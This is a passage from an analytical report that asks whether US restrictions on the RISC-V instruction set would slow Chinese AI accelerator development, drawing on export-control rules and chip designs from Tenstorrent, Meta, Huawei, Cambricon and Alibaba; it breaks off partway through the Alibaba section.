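# Would restricting RISC-V constrain Chinese AI accelerator development?

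## What an instruction set is, and what restricting RISC-V could mean

An instruction set architecture (instruction set, or ISA) specifies the commands a processor can execute, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program. Software controls hardware only through these commands, so a program compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor built for another. Most companies that design general-purpose processors license an existing instruction set instead of inventing their own. AMD licenses Intel's, and Apple licenses one from Arm, a British company. Intel and Arm decide who may use their instruction sets and on what terms.

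RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is the open alternative, which anyone may implement without a licence fee. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley designed it for research and teaching. RISC-V International, which maintains it, records in its *Introduction* to the manual that they came to hope industry would adopt it as a free standard too. The organisation moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020, partly to avoid the politics around chips, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

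Chinese chip designers like RISC-V because it reduces their reliance on foreign technology. In November 2023, members of the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the Commerce Secretary that RISC-V could undermine US export controls, a worry that CSET judged premature. Those controls target AI accelerators, which are chips built mainly to do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks and include data-centre GPUs. How much a restriction would slow Chinese work on these chips depends heavily on what "RISC-V" means. People use the name for a document, processor designs, software and finished chips, and the US government has a different degree of power over each.

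### The specification, the core design, the toolchain and the chip

The RISC-V specification is a document that defines what each instruction does and how its bits are laid out, but leaves the circuit design to engineers. RISC-V International publishes the current edition, dated January 2026, on a public website, the *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*.

A core design (core IP) is a finished processor design that implements an instruction set. It consists of files, mostly source code in a hardware description language, that a chip maker licenses and builds into a larger chip. Most of the engineering skill goes into the core design, and two cores that run the same program can differ enormously in speed and power draw. Companies can charge for their core designs even though the RISC-V instruction set is free. SiFive in California and Codasip in Munich do so, while lowRISC, a non-profit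 company in Cambridge, England, gives away a core called Ibex.

The toolchain consists of the compilers, debuggers and libraries that turn programs into a chip's instructions. The two main compiler families, GNU and LLVM, are open source and support RISC-V. If no compiler supports an instruction, few programmers will use it, because they have to write it in by hand.

A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, manufactures the chip from the completed design. One chip can hold many cores, and these can use different instruction sets.

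Restricting one of these four would not necessarily restrict the others. Washington could stop SiFive from selling cores in China, for example, and Chinese engineers could still read the specification, compile with LLVM and send their own designs to a foundry.

### RISC-V's base, its extensions and the space for private instructions

RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* defines the simplest full-size base of RISC-V, which has 40 instructions. They work on 32 registers, the slots inside a processor that hold the numbers in use, each 32 bits wide. Software can use these instructions to imitate almost anything the extensions add, but more slowly. The exception is atomic operations, which let several cores share memory without corrupting it and need their own hardware.

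ADDI ("add immediate") is a typical instruction. It takes the number in one register, adds a small constant written into the instruction itself, and puts the result in another register. The constant has 12 bits and a sign, so it runs from −2,048 to 2,047. If the sum is too big for the register, the processor drops the excess bits and carries on. To set register x5 to the value of x6 plus one, the compiler emits these 32 bits:

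| Field | Constant | Source register | Variant | Destination register | Opcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width in bits | 12 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Value | 000000000001 | 00110 | 000 | 00101 | 0010011 |
| Meaning | 1 | x6 | add | x5 | arithmetic with a constant |

Every processor built on this base must treat that string of bits in the same way. The instruction set does not specify how the adder works, how many additions the processor can do at once or what process a foundry uses to make it.

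An extension is an added group of instructions. The manual's chapter on extensions, which Five EmbedDev reproduces, explains that every RISC-V processor must implement one of the base instruction sets, while extensions are optional. RISC-V International's *Preface* to the manual lists the ratified extensions with their version numbers, including M for multiplication and division and A for atomic operations. Committees handle ratification. EDACafe's *RISC-V International Reaches Ratification Milestone*, a reprinted press release, reports 75 technical working groups and describes the development, review and approval process that each extension must pass.

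Two extensions matter most for AI. The vector extension, for arithmetic on rows of numbers, was ratified in 2021. According to ServeTheHome's write-up of SiFive slides, programmers can write vector code so that one compiled program runs correctly on anything from a 32-bit embedded part to an AI accelerator with a 2,048-bit datapath. Matrix arithmetic, which neural networks need far more of, is much less settled. In RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026), a record of its technical steering committee, members are still discussing the charter of a task group for one matrix extension and the aims of two others meant to complement it. A task group starts drafting only after it has a charter, so a company that wanted RISC-V matrix instructions in early 2026 had to write its own.

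RISC-V leaves room for designers to add their own instructions. The last seven bits of an instruction, called the opcode, identify its family. RISC-V International has set aside two families, custom-0 and custom-1, in its published opcode map and promised that no future standard extension will use them. Two more are available to designers who don't want the planned 128-bit version of RISC-V. Each family leaves 25 bits to fill, which allows about 33 million bit patterns. Without asking anybody, a designer can add an instruction to custom-0 that multiplies two blocks of numbers. No one else's compiler will support it, so the designer has to extend the toolchain as well.

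### The parts of an accelerator and its server

A typical AI server holds several accelerators and one or two host CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and send work to the accelerators. Inside each accelerator, small processors called control cores sequence the work, compute addresses and issue commands to the arithmetic units. In response to these commands, data moves in from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it quickly. The matrix engine then multiplies blocks of numbers, which provides most of the accelerator's performance. The vector unit handles the steps between multiplications, such as rescaling a row of results. Fast links carry data to neighbouring accelerators. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators that the fastest links join closely enough to work almost as one machine.

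Designers could use RISC-V in the host CPU, the control cores, the vector unit or, through custom instructions, the commands to the matrix engine. They could also use it in none of these. CSET points out that specialised AI chips, such as AMD's and Nvidia's, typically use an instruction set the company developed in-house. The memory stacks and the wires between chips do not depend on the choice of instruction set.

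### Four forms a restriction could take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, would write most restrictions. The published specification is hard to control because copies are everywhere and, as CSET notes, BIS cannot stop a body outside the United States from publishing its standards or admitting Chinese members. Restrictions would therefore have to target things related to the specification.

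BIS could bar US persons (citizens, residents and companies) from standards work, which CSET considers the bureau's only clear option against RISC-V as a standard. Americans would have to give up work like that in the February 2026 committee record. Members reviewed the matrix charter and a plan for a server chip task group that is to write a specification, a test specification and a test suite. The presenter stressed how much the group would need members' contributions. Everything already ratified would stay available to everyone. The ban would hurt extensions that are still unfinished, and the effect would take years to show in a product.

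The US could also require a licence to export US core designs. The legal footing looks firmer here, because core designs reach buyers as files. BIS has long counted sending source code abroad, or offering software for download abroad, as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In a fairly close precedent, BIS told makers of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out chips, in 2025 that they needed a licence to sell to China. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS dropped the requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. So the government can control an input to chip design at short notice, and it can also trade the control away within months. A licence rule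 on US cores would not cover cores that Chinese firms design themselves, and it would not obviously reach European suppliers.

Limiting US toolchain support is the vaguest of the proposals. The compilers are public code, so when an American engineer improves LLVM's handling of RISC-V for a US customer, Chinese chip designers can use the improvement too. There seems to be no way to ban that use without also banning the engineer's work for the US customer. A rule could more plausibly forbid American firms from selling tools, support contracts or tuned libraries to Chinese designers of RISC-V chips, particularly for custom instructions that the public compilers do not cover.

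The most severe measure would forbid foundries from making certain RISC-V chips for Chinese customers. The United States can reach foundries abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made elsewhere if their makers used American technology. In 2020, BIS extended that rule to any firm that uses US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service. A similar rule for RISC-V would be hard to enforce because a foundry receives a layout, millions of shapes on many layers, and cannot easily tell from it which instruction set the finished chip will run. The foundry would have to rely on the customer's word. The rule would also have to define which chips it covers. There are more than 13 billion RISC-V cores on the market, according to the EDACafe release, and a great many of them are tiny controllers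 in cheap devices. Any rule that spared them would need a performance threshold, like the existing chip controls. SMIC and other foundries inside China have less reason to comply, and the United States can put pressure on them mainly through the machines they buy.

### The controls already in force

The main US controls on AI chips are based on performance, memory, manufacturing technology and who the customer is, and none of them depends on which instruction set a chip uses. The Congressional Research Service counts open-source technology among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China. The rules' usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

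- Chip sales: exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and BIS used to presume that it would refuse. Since January 15, 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out, it decides case by case on chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth (about the level of Nvidia's H200), on condition that a US laboratory tests every shipment and that sales to China and Macau stay within half of US sales of the same product.

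- Chinese companies abroad: the licence requirement for chips also covers the foreign operations of firms with headquarters in China, which BIS confirmed in guidance that Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) describes. The rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the buyer is, with an exception for certain US-headquartered companies.

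- Chipmaking equipment: the October 2022 rules restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, and also stop US persons from servicing them without a licence. The US government has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other main suppliers, to bring their controls into line.

- HBM: in 2024 BIS placed controls on high-bandwidth memory for the whole of China. A wider foreign direct product rule extended them to South Korean firms that operate there.

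- Foundry services: when a chip designer lacks approved or authorised status, foundries and packaging companies must presume that its advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The purpose, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the Korean trade paper Electronic Times, is to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

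- Remote access: BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, which let Chinese companies use restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Since November 19, 2026 exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo; that is about 760 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses rated arithmetic performance as a multiple of the H100's.

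## What RISC-V does inside an accelerator: the Tenstorrent design

Tenstorrent, a chip company, sells AI accelerators that contain hundreds of small RISC-V processors. It publishes a manual for their instruction set and the source code of its software, so outsiders can study these chips in unusual detail. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026) describes a working simulator of two generations, Wormhole and Blackhole, built entirely from this public material and the authors' own measurements on the hardware. Tenstorrent is not a Chinese company, but its design shows which parts of an accelerator RISC-V can supply and which must come from elsewhere.

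### Inside a Tensix core

A Wormhole chip is a grid of identical blocks called Tensix cores, usually with 64 available to the programmer. Each Tensix core contains about 1.5 megabytes of memory, a matrix engine, a vector unit, connections to two on-chip networks, and five RISC-V control cores, which Tenstorrent calls "baby cores".

The control cores are very simple processors. Each is a 32-bit core that runs at 1 GHz and starts at most one instruction per cycle, according to *Assessing Performance and Porting Strategies for Gravitational N-Body Simulations* (2026). In its guide for assembly programmers, Tenstorrent lists their instruction set as RV32IM, the 32-bit base that includes ADDI plus the M extension for multiplying and dividing whole numbers. The cores have no floating-point instructions, although neural networks mostly work with floating-point numbers. They also have no caches and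 run no operating system.

In *Libtt* (2026), Moritz and Dong describe a compiler and runtime they wrote for the newer Blackhole chip, whose control cores add a few small extensions to RV32IM. They state that the five processors "perform none of a model's arithmetic".

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

The hardware works on tiles, which are blocks of 32 by 32 numbers. To multiply two matrices, software cuts both into tiles, and each tile of the result is a sum of tile products. For two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, that sum has 32 terms. Each Tensix core gets a share of the result tiles, and its control cores go through the following steps for each tile.

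1. The first control core finds free space in the Tensix core's memory and commands an on-chip network to copy in one tile from each matrix. A tile of 16-bit numbers takes up 2,048 bytes. Once the tiles have arrived, the control core marks them as ready.
2. A second control core, which has been waiting for that mark, commands a circuit called the unpacker to load both tiles into the matrix engine's input registers. The unpacker converts the number format on the way if necessary.
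3. A third control core issues matrix instructions. Each instruction multiplies a block of 8 by 16 numbers by a block of 16 by 16, which takes 2,048 multiplications and as many additions, and the engine can start one such instruction every cycle. A pair of tiles needs 16 of them. The engine adds each product to a running total in its output registers, and the first three steps repeat until the total includes all 32 products.
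4. A fourth control core commands a circuit called the packer to copy the finished tile from the output registers back to memory.
5. The fifth control core commands a network to send the tile to the chip's external memory or to another Tensix core.

These stages overlap, so the next tiles can arrive while the matrix engine works on the current ones. The numbers in the matrices never pass through a RISC-V processor. *Exploring Fast Fourier Transforms on the Tenstorrent Wormhole* (Brown, Davies and Le Clair, 2025) explains that the control cores command the unpacker and packer, which read and write memory directly, so the cores don't become a bottleneck.

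In the best case, at low precision, each pair of tiles takes 16 instructions. The engine's multipliers are narrow, so a single pass uses only the leading bits of each number. According to Moritz and Dong, covering every bit of BF16, a common 16-bit AI format, takes four passes, or 64 instructions.

### The co-processor and its instruction set

The matrix engine, the vector unit, the unpacker and the packer belong to a co-processor with its own instruction set, which Tenstorrent designed and revises with each generation of chip. Its instructions are 32 bits long, like RISC-V's, but the two sets are otherwise unrelated. Even the vector unit, which handles 32 numbers at a time, uses Tenstorrent's instructions instead of the RISC-V vector extension.

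The control cores can issue these instructions in two ways. One is Tenstorrent's own RISC-V extension, .ttinsn, which lets a programmer place a co-processor instruction directly in a RISC-V program. When a control core reaches such an instruction, it passes it on and continues with its own work. Tenstorrent encoded the extension in bit patterns that the standard sets aside for 16-bit compressed instructions, which the control cores don't support, instead of using the custom-0 family.

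The other way to issue instructions needs no extension. The co-processor's input is mapped to a memory address, and when the control core writes a 32-bit number to that address, the number is issued as an instruction. Any processor that can write to memory could do the same, whatever its instruction set. So the matrix engine depends fairly little on RISC-V, although .ttinsn makes issuing instructions faster and more convenient.

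The matrix engine can accept an instruction every cycle. If the control core had to issue each one separately, it would have no cycles left for running loops, computing addresses or waiting for data. Brown and Arshad describe a front end in the co-processor, between the core and the engine, that can replay a sequence of instructions several times or expand one instruction into a longer stream. This lets a slow control core keep a fast engine busy, provided the programmer has set up the sequence well.

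RISC-V gives Tenstorrent a ready-made specification for a small processor and a ready-made compiler. Tenstorrent's toolchain uses the standard RISC-V version of GCC with custom linker scripts, which determine where each program sits in memory. A programmer writes three short C++ programs, one to read data, one to compute and one to write data, and the toolchain splits the compute program across three control cores. Moritz and Dong ship a copy of the same compiler inside their library because the programs compile on the user's machine. If Tenstorrent had designed its own control instruction set, it would also have had to write and maintain a compiler for it.

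### The RISC-V share of one core's capacity

The matrix engine's 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions make 4,096 operations per cycle. At 1 GHz that comes to 4.096 trillion operations per second, which is the theoretical limit that Arshad and Brown (2026), in *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator*, give for the engine in one Wormhole core. Suppose that each of the five control cores completes one operation per cycle. Together they manage 5 billion per second, so their share is

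5 billion ÷ 4,096 billion ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%.

Assuming one operation per cycle overstates the control cores' speed. Brown and Arshad timed individual instructions on a Blackhole card and found that a matrix instruction took 1.06 cycles on average, close to the ideal. A control core needed about 2 cycles for a multiplication, 33 for a division, and 8 to load a number from the Tensix core's memory, although it can do other work while it waits for the load. The multiplication and division were also on whole numbers, so a neural network in floating point could barely use them.

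Using the 16-bit rating instead of the 8-bit one pushes the figure the other way. *Stencil Computations on Tenstorrent Wormhole* (Piarulli and De Sensi, 2026) lists a single-chip Wormhole card at 262 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 74 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The card's 320 control cores could do at most 320 billion per second, or 0.4% of the 16-bit rating. At either precision, RISC-V provides practically none of the rated arithmetic performance that the US controls measure.

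### Idle arithmetic units

A share of 0.1% understates how much the chip needs its control cores, because the matrix engine stands idle whenever data or instructions arrive late. *RISC-V躍居AI推論時代運算主流 台灣供應鏈迎接「開放」新契機* (siliconpress, 2026) reports on remarks at a conference in Taipei by the chief technology officer of Andes, a Taiwanese company that licenses RISC-V core designs. He argued that although the arithmetic units may supply most of the performance, expensive hardware goes to waste if the control processor cannot schedule its work. Andes has an obvious interest in saying so, but measurements on Tenstorrent's chips also support the argument.

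Brown and colleagues programmed one Tensix core to compute a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, on 16,384 numbers. It took 14.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.9 milliseconds when everything but the arithmetic was switched off. Almost all the difference came from rearranging data, because the transform combines different pairs of numbers at each step. In this first version, the numbers did pass through the control cores, which loaded each one from memory and stored it somewhere else.

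The researchers then tried several remedies, each on top of the last:

| Version | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| First version | 14.39 |
| Data split into chunks, so that the stages overlap | 9.38 |
| Copying moved to a scalar unit in the co-processor | 7.56 |
| Copies made 128 bits at a time where possible | 6.61 |
| One rearrangement per step instead of two | 5.31 |
| One core of a server CPU, for comparison | 1.85 |

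Better control made the program 2.7 times as fast with the same matrix engine and vector unit. Part of that gain came from moving work off the RISC-V cores, which are good at issuing commands but poor at handling data themselves. But a Fourier transform shuffles data much more than a neural network does, so the ratio of 14.4 to 0.9 probably exaggerates the problem for AI.

Piarulli and De Sensi ran into the same weakness with a stencil computation, which repeatedly replaces each point on a grid with the average of its four neighbours. Earlier work on Tenstorrent's first chip had found the control cores too slow at rearranging the data, so Piarulli and De Sensi used the host CPU for that step. In a version that recast the problem as matrix multiplication, the CPU's work took about 90% of the running time and the accelerator's about 5%. A version without matrix multiplication was about 75 times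 as fast because it avoided most of the rearranging.

Arshad and Brown found a more severe bottleneck in a fluid dynamics kernel. Their first version reached only 6.02 billion operations per second on 128 Tensix cores because the host had to reorder data between two phases of the calculation. After they fixed this, the same cores reached 242.97 billion, about 40 times as fast but still less than 0.2% of the card's theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic. In both studies, the host was the slow component, not the RISC-V control cores. The results are therefore evidence that peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to actual speed, but only weak evidence about the control cores.

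Language models have more regular data, and the available gains look smaller. A Chinese team from KylinSoft, the openKylin community and the National University of Defense Technology tested three Qwen models on a Wormhole card (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Operator Fusion for LLM Inference on the Tensix Architecture*). Normally the chip runs one program to normalise a row of numbers, writes the result to external memory, then runs a second program that reads it back and multiplies it by a matrix. The team fused the two programs so that the intermediate result never leaves the Tensix cores.

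On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fusion cut the time for the attention step by 37.44% but the time for a whole layer by only 7.91%. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the whole-layer time by 3.58%. Fusion reduces memory traffic as well as the time between programs, so the part of the saving due to control alone must be smaller than these figures. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The time spent starting programs adds up because a language model runs so many of them. Moritz and Dong report that a small program, such as one that adds two arrays, takes about 5 microseconds on all 110 Tensix cores that Blackhole makes available, and about 2 microseconds if it runs only on the cores that have work. By comparison, Blackhole's matrix engines could in principle multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices in under 4 microseconds at the lowest precision. Running Qwen3.8-27B on four chips requires more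 than 1,000 programs for every decoding step, the pass that produces the next token. If all of them were as short as the addition, they would take 2 to 5 milliseconds.

Moritz and Dong tried to reduce this delay in software. Their compiler fuses operations and launches each program only on the cores that need it. The chip can also record a sequence of commands and replay it later when the host sends a single command. A model answering one user often works on a single row of numbers, which fills one of a tile's 32 rows, so a program that moves whole tiles can move 32 times as much data as it needs. Some of Moritz and Dong's programs move only the rows in use.

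Their library applies nearly 400 patches to Tenstorrent's software, changing more than 50,000 lines, and adds about 15,000 lines of new code. Many of the patches fix errors in how operations behave and are unrelated to speed. The speed improvements mostly concern which data to move, when to move it and how much work to do in one program. A team would face much the same problems if the control cores used another simple instruction set. An accelerator therefore depends heavily on good control, which depends mainly on its programmers and compilers and less on RISC-V.

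### RISC-V in Nvidia's and Meta's chips

RISC-V has a smaller role in Nvidia's GPUs. Embedded RISC-V controllers handle management tasks, such as starting up the chip, while the arithmetic runs on Nvidia's own instruction set. At the Taipei conference, the chairman of Andes said that Nvidia ships more than a billion chips with RISC-V cores each year, across graphics, networking and AI. The number seems more plausible as a count of cores, since one GPU can hold many of them. Either way, it measures how common RISC-V is in Nvidia's products, not how much of their computing it does.

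RISC-V has a larger role in Meta's accelerator. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the MTIA-2i, the second generation of a chip that Meta designed mainly for running trained models. The chip has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two RISC-V cores and several fixed-function units, including one for matrix multiplication and another for common vector operations. The RISC-V cores issue commands to these units, much as Tenstorrent's control cores do. Meta included two cores so that the units would not have to wait for commands.

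One of the two cores also implements the standard RISC-V vector extension and does arithmetic itself. Meta's compiler sends an operation to a fixed-function unit if it can, since those are fastest. The vector core handles the rest, such as unusual operations and number formats that the other units don't support. That can be a lot of operations, because the full library of PyTorch, the software framework Meta uses to write its models, has more than 540 built-in operators. The RISC-V cores also fetch data when it is laid out too irregularly in memory for the circuits that copy regular blocks.

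The standard extension saves Meta work here because most vector operations in its compiler correspond directly to standard RISC-V instructions, and Meta can pass the compiler's output to Clang, a public compiler built on LLVM, to produce the final program. However, a core that is busy with vector arithmetic issues fewer commands, so the compiler has to balance the load between the two cores.

Performance also depends on spreading work evenly across the whole grid. Some attention calculations have rows that need much more work than others. Zhu and colleagues report that assigning rows in a zigzag order, so that each processing element gets a mix of long and short ones, made a production workload up to 80% faster than giving each element a consecutive block.

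Tenstorrent has also added more capable RISC-V processors to its own design. In a talk at Argonne National Laboratory, it listed 16 larger cores, called x280s, among the changes in Blackhole. It recommended using CPU cores for conditional logic and "traditional math", and Tensix cores for large vector and matrix calculations.

### A scale of dependence

These designs can be put on a scale according to the most demanding job that RISC-V does in them.

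| Level | What the RISC-V cores do | Example | Instructions for matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management only | Start-up and other housekeeping | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia's own |
| Control | Direct data movement and issue commands to the arithmetic units | Tenstorrent's Tensix core | Tenstorrent's own |
| Vector arithmetic | Control, plus operations that the fixed-function units cannot handle | Meta's MTIA-2i | Meta's own |
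| Matrix instructions | Control, vector arithmetic and matrix arithmetic in one program | Semidynamics' Cervell | RISC-V with tensor extensions |

At the management level, a customer's programs never touch RISC-V, so the chip maker could change the controllers without requiring anything of customers. The control cores are more closely tied to the software because every data-movement program has to be compiled for them. RISC-V is still optional there, since Huawei's accelerators do this work with a scalar unit that runs Huawei's own instruction set. At the vector level, the chip also uses RISC-V to compute some of its results and relies on public compilers' support for the vector extension.

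Semidynamics, a Spanish company that began by licensing RISC-V core designs, goes furthest. Its Cervell design combines a RISC-V core, a vector unit and a tensor unit, which does the matrix arithmetic, under a single software stack. One of its vice-presidents told the Taipei conference that buyers of accelerators with closed instruction sets often have to wait for the next chip to run a new kind of model, whereas Cervell's customers can adapt their software. Semidynamics has a commercial interest in this claim, and Meta's fallback core shows that a chip can get some of this flexibility at the vector level. The P920 chip from China's Stream Computing also belongs near the top of the scale.

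The RISC-V standard gives the least help with matrix arithmetic to designers at this top level, who depend on RISC-V the most. *MX* (2024) reports that Arm, Intel and IBM already offered matrix instructions, while RISC-V had a vector extension and several unofficial matrix extensions from researchers. Without a ratified matrix extension, companies have had to write their own instructions, and a US ban on standards work would not take those away.

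## Instruction sets in the leading Chinese accelerators

Huawei and Cambricon, an AI chip specialist, supply about three-quarters of the AI accelerators that Chinese companies make. Both use their own instruction sets for their chips' main computing, so neither needs RISC-V for it. Morgan Stanley projected in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*, that Huawei would take 62% of China's domestic accelerator market that year, Cambricon 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each, leaving about 14% for all other makers.

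The remaining quarter's instruction sets are harder to identify because product announcements and listing documents tend to give a chip's speed and memory but not its instruction set.

### How Huawei's DaVinci core works

Huawei builds its Ascend accelerators from DaVinci cores, a design its engineers presented at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019) describes three units in each core: a scalar unit that works on single numbers, a vector unit that works on rows of numbers, and a matrix engine, which Huawei calls the cube unit, that works on blocks of numbers.

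The cube unit multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers together. This takes 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, multiplications, which the unit can do in one cycle. The first Ascend 910 had 32 of these cores running at 1 GHz and was rated at 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

In Huawei's *Basic Architecture*, part of its guide for programmers, the company explains how the core runs a program:

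1. Instructions for all the units enter the core's instruction cache in a single stream.
2. The scalar unit executes the scalar instructions immediately. These count loops, choose between branches and compute addresses.
3. The scalar unit puts every other instruction into a queue. The cube unit has one queue, the vector unit has another, and three data-moving circuits have one each.
4. The data-moving circuits copy blocks of numbers from external memory into a buffer inside the core, and from there into two smaller buffers beside the cube unit.
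5. The cube unit multiplies the blocks and leaves the result in another buffer. A further circuit converts the number format if necessary and writes the result back to external memory.

Instructions in the same queue start in order, while separate queues run in parallel. When a multiplication has to wait for its data, the program needs two extra instructions. One sets a flag once the data has been copied, and the other holds up the cube unit's queue until the flag is set.

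Tenstorrent's Tensix core does the same jobs in much the same way, but it uses RISC-V processors to issue the commands, while Huawei uses the scalar unit. Huawei likens this unit to a "mini CPU". It is weak compared with a host CPU, and Huawei advises programmers to minimize if/else branches and single-number calculations.

Liao and colleagues describe Huawei's software stack for the core as having an instruction set at the bottom and a compiler for Huawei's own dialect of C directly above it. Neither their paper nor the programmers' guide gives the instructions' bit patterns, so outsiders cannot compare the instructions one by one with those of another instruction set. However, nothing in either document suggests that the core uses RISC-V, and developers program the core with Huawei's own tools.

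### From one scalar unit to three

In the first Ascend 910, the cube unit and the vector unit shared one scalar unit. Huawei separated the cube and vector units after the early versions of the 910B, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026), a paper on multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros. Since then, each AI core has had one cube core and two vector cores, each with its own scalar unit and instruction stream. The cube and vector cores can therefore run different programs at the same time.

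The 2024 version of the Ascend 910 has two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Each die has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). With one scalar unit per core for control, the package has 144 scalar units.

The newest design in the programmers' guide keeps the three scalar units and adds some GPU features. According to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, each vector core can run up to 2,048 threads, with four hardware schedulers distributing the work. An auxiliary scalar unit handles single-number calculations inside vector functions. The page doesn't name a product, but the features it describes match those of the Ascend 950, which went into commercial use in 2026. In slides on the LLVM compiler project's website, Huawei (2026) describes the scalar unit's role on its Atlas 950 system as "issue, control,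 dispatch".

As in the Tensix core, the control hardware contributes almost nothing to the rated arithmetic. The cube core in version 351x does 4,096 multiplications and as many additions per cycle. If each of the three scalar units did one operation per cycle, their share would be

3 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.0004, or about 0.04%.

Since 2019, Huawei has reorganised and then extended this control path, and in its documents it describes all of that work in terms of its own scalar unit. The DaVinci core ranks below even the control level on the previous section's scale of dependence, because RISC-V has no documented role in it.

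### Arm processors on Ascend chips

An accelerator can also include general-purpose CPU cores, which can run an operating system or take over work poorly suited to the arithmetic units. A designer could easily use RISC-V for these cores, though Huawei uses Arm.

The 2019 diagram of the Ascend 910 shows four clusters of four TaiShan cores. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, identifies them as the Arm v8.2 cores from Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server processor. They can run a full operating system, so the chip can work without an external host. The smaller Ascend 310, for devices outside data centres, has eight Arm Cortex-A55 cores and one Arm Cortex-M3, a tiny processor for real-time functions.

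The Ascend 950 still has Arm-compatible cores. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on AI hardware, bases his description on Huawei's white paper for the chip. He lists eight Linx816 cores, in four clusters of two, and gives their instruction set as ARMv8-A. That is half as many cores as in the first 910, although each can run two threads.

Huawei calls these processors AI CPUs. *Ascend-RaBitQ* (2026), a paper on searching very large datasets, describes their role as handling control-heavy tasks such as sorting and scheduling. Its search system pipelines work across the AI CPUs and the DaVinci cores so that both run at once. The paper doesn't give the AI CPUs' instruction set. For the versions between the first 910 and the 950, Arm is the obvious guess, since Huawei used it both before and after.

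The outside instruction set that Ascend is documented to depend on is therefore Arm's. Restricting RISC-V would affect this part of the chip only if Huawei lost access to Arm or chose to drop it, and wanted to replace it with RISC-V.

### Cambricon's MLU instruction set

Cambricon is the most explicit of the Chinese makers about its instruction set. In its annual report for 2025, *中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), it states that its system software and all its chips and processor cores use its own MLU instruction set, across its products for data centres, edge servers and consumer devices. It holds 233 patents on instruction sets, 61 of them outside China. It is developing a new version of MLU with improvements for training and running large language models and models that generate images and video.

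Cambricon's published instruction set for neural networks gives an idea of what such a design contains. *Hardware Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Tensor Computations of ML Models* (2020), a survey, sorts its instructions into a few groups:

- arithmetic and logic on matrices and vectors
- data transfer
- control, meaning jumps and conditional branches
- special operations for neural networks, such as filling a vector with random numbers between 0 and 1
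- extra matrix operations for updating a model's weights during training.

The control instructions are relevant here because a processor needs branches and jumps to run loops. If its own instruction set includes them, it can sequence its work without a RISC-V or Arm core. The commercial MLU instruction set may differ from the published one, and the annual report does not list its instructions, but Cambricon seems unlikely to have dropped instructions as basic as branches and jumps.

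Cambricon has to write its own tools because it uses its own instruction set. It has designed a programming language called BANG and a compiler that translates BANG programs into the chip's instructions. The company spent 357 million yuan on system software in 2025, about 31% of its spending on research projects that year, and 2.5 billion yuan over the life of the project. Most of that probably went on software that an accelerator needs whatever its instruction set, such as mathematical libraries and support for PyTorch, so a RISC-V design would save only part of the cost.

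Cambricon says less about the other processors on its chips, and the report does not describe an on-chip CPU or small management controllers. The suppliers it lists include companies that license chip designs. Cambricon warns investors that those supplies are at risk because it is on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. So some parts of its chips may well come from other companies, even though the AI cores are its own.

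### Alibaba's Zhenwu and Baidu's Kunlun

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, makes the Zhenwu accelerators and officially unveiled the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* (2026) describes the 810E as having a "self-developed parallel computing architecture". T-Head plans to upgrade that architecture in the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028.

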